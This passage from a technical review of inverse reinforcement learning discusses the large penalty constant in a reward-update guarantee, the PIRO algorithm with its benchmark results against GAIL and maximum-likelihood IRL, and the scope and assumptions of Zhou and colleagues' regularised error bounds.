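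The size of the constant C makes the guarantee much less useful than it sounds. Changing the reward by at most ε can raise ℓ_old by no more than 2ε/(1 − γ), because each policy's discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ). But C is at least 2/(1 − γ)², so the penalty is always larger than the gain. With γ = 0.99, four actions and rewards of up to 1, the gain is at most 200ε and the penalty is about 2.7 billion times ε. The exact solution is therefore to leave the reward unchanged, which keeps the likelihood from falling but also from improving. A penalty proportional to ε² would at least allow small steps.

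Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and that the procedure can stall at the old reward. Their practical algorithm, proximal inverse reward optimisation (PIRO), replaces C with an adjustable number μ:

1. Improve the policy with a few rounds of soft actor-critic under the current reward.
2. Take several gradient steps on the reward, with μ times the size of the change as a penalty. PIRO measures this size over sampled states and actions, as the square root of the summed squared changes.
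3. Increase μ if the reward changed by much more than a target amount, and decrease it if the change was much smaller.

The proof no longer applies, so support for PIRO comes from its benchmarks. The table shows average returns over five runs. Each method had one expert trajectory per task, but ten for the pen task, in which a robot hand manipulates a pen. Maximum-likelihood IRL follows nearly the same procedure but doesn't limit how much the reward changes.

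| Task | Expert | GAIL | Maximum-likelihood IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 4,158 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Ant in a small maze | 35.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 25.7 |
| Pen | 1,062.5 | −8.7 | −251.2 | 254.0 |

On the walking robots, maximum-likelihood IRL was already close to the expert, and PIRO improved on it by 1% to 18%. PIRO's advantage was larger on the maze and pen tasks, although it reached only a quarter of the expert's return on the pen task. One iteration of PIRO takes 96 to 178 seconds, about as long as maximum-likelihood IRL, while GAIL takes 3 to 14 seconds.

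These scores again come from policies trained alongside the reward. In EvIL's experiments and in Glazer and colleagues', such scores were a poor guide to the quality of the reward. Chen and colleagues also tested PIRO's reward separately. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, they added random wind and trained a policy on the learned reward. The policy landed well in most of the examples they show, but failed in some. On a 7×7 grid, the learned reward map looked much like the true one. Neither test is as demanding as retraining the ant or the humanoid from scratch.

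### How far the theory reaches

Zhou and colleagues prove a different kind of guarantee, for an algorithm that regularises both sides of the contest. It penalises the squared reward in the states that the expert and the learner visit, and it penalises the policy for moving away from a fixed reference policy. After K practice episodes and N expert trajectories, the remaining error is at most proportional to

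1/K + 1/N

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes twice as much data, whereas it takes four times as much at the usual rate of 1/√N. The result holds even if the expert acts randomly.

The error here is the gap in the regularised objective. Training can solve the regularised problem perfectly and still leave the policy some distance from the expert's, as with the agent that stops at 0.5. Zhou and colleagues state that their rates don't carry over to ordinary imitation, because that would also require counting the bias from the two penalties.

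The bound implies that the final mixture of policies is nearly optimal for the average of all the rewards from training, once the penalties are included. A new policy trained to the optimum on this average reward, under the same penalties, should then behave much like the mixture. The paper does not prove this inference, which applies only in the original environment.

The theorem covers tables, linear rewards and more general classes of functions, as long as their complexity is bounded. One measure of that complexity, the eluder dimension, reflects how often a learner that has fitted all the earlier states can still be wrong about a new one. The class of rewards must also be convex, meaning that the average of any two rewards in the class is also in the class. Weighted sums of fixed features satisfy this, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't, because averaging the outputs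 of two networks usually takes a network twice as large. The algorithm also has to solve its regression problems exactly and explore with bonuses calculated from the whole class of value functions, which GAIL, f-IRL and PIRO don't do.
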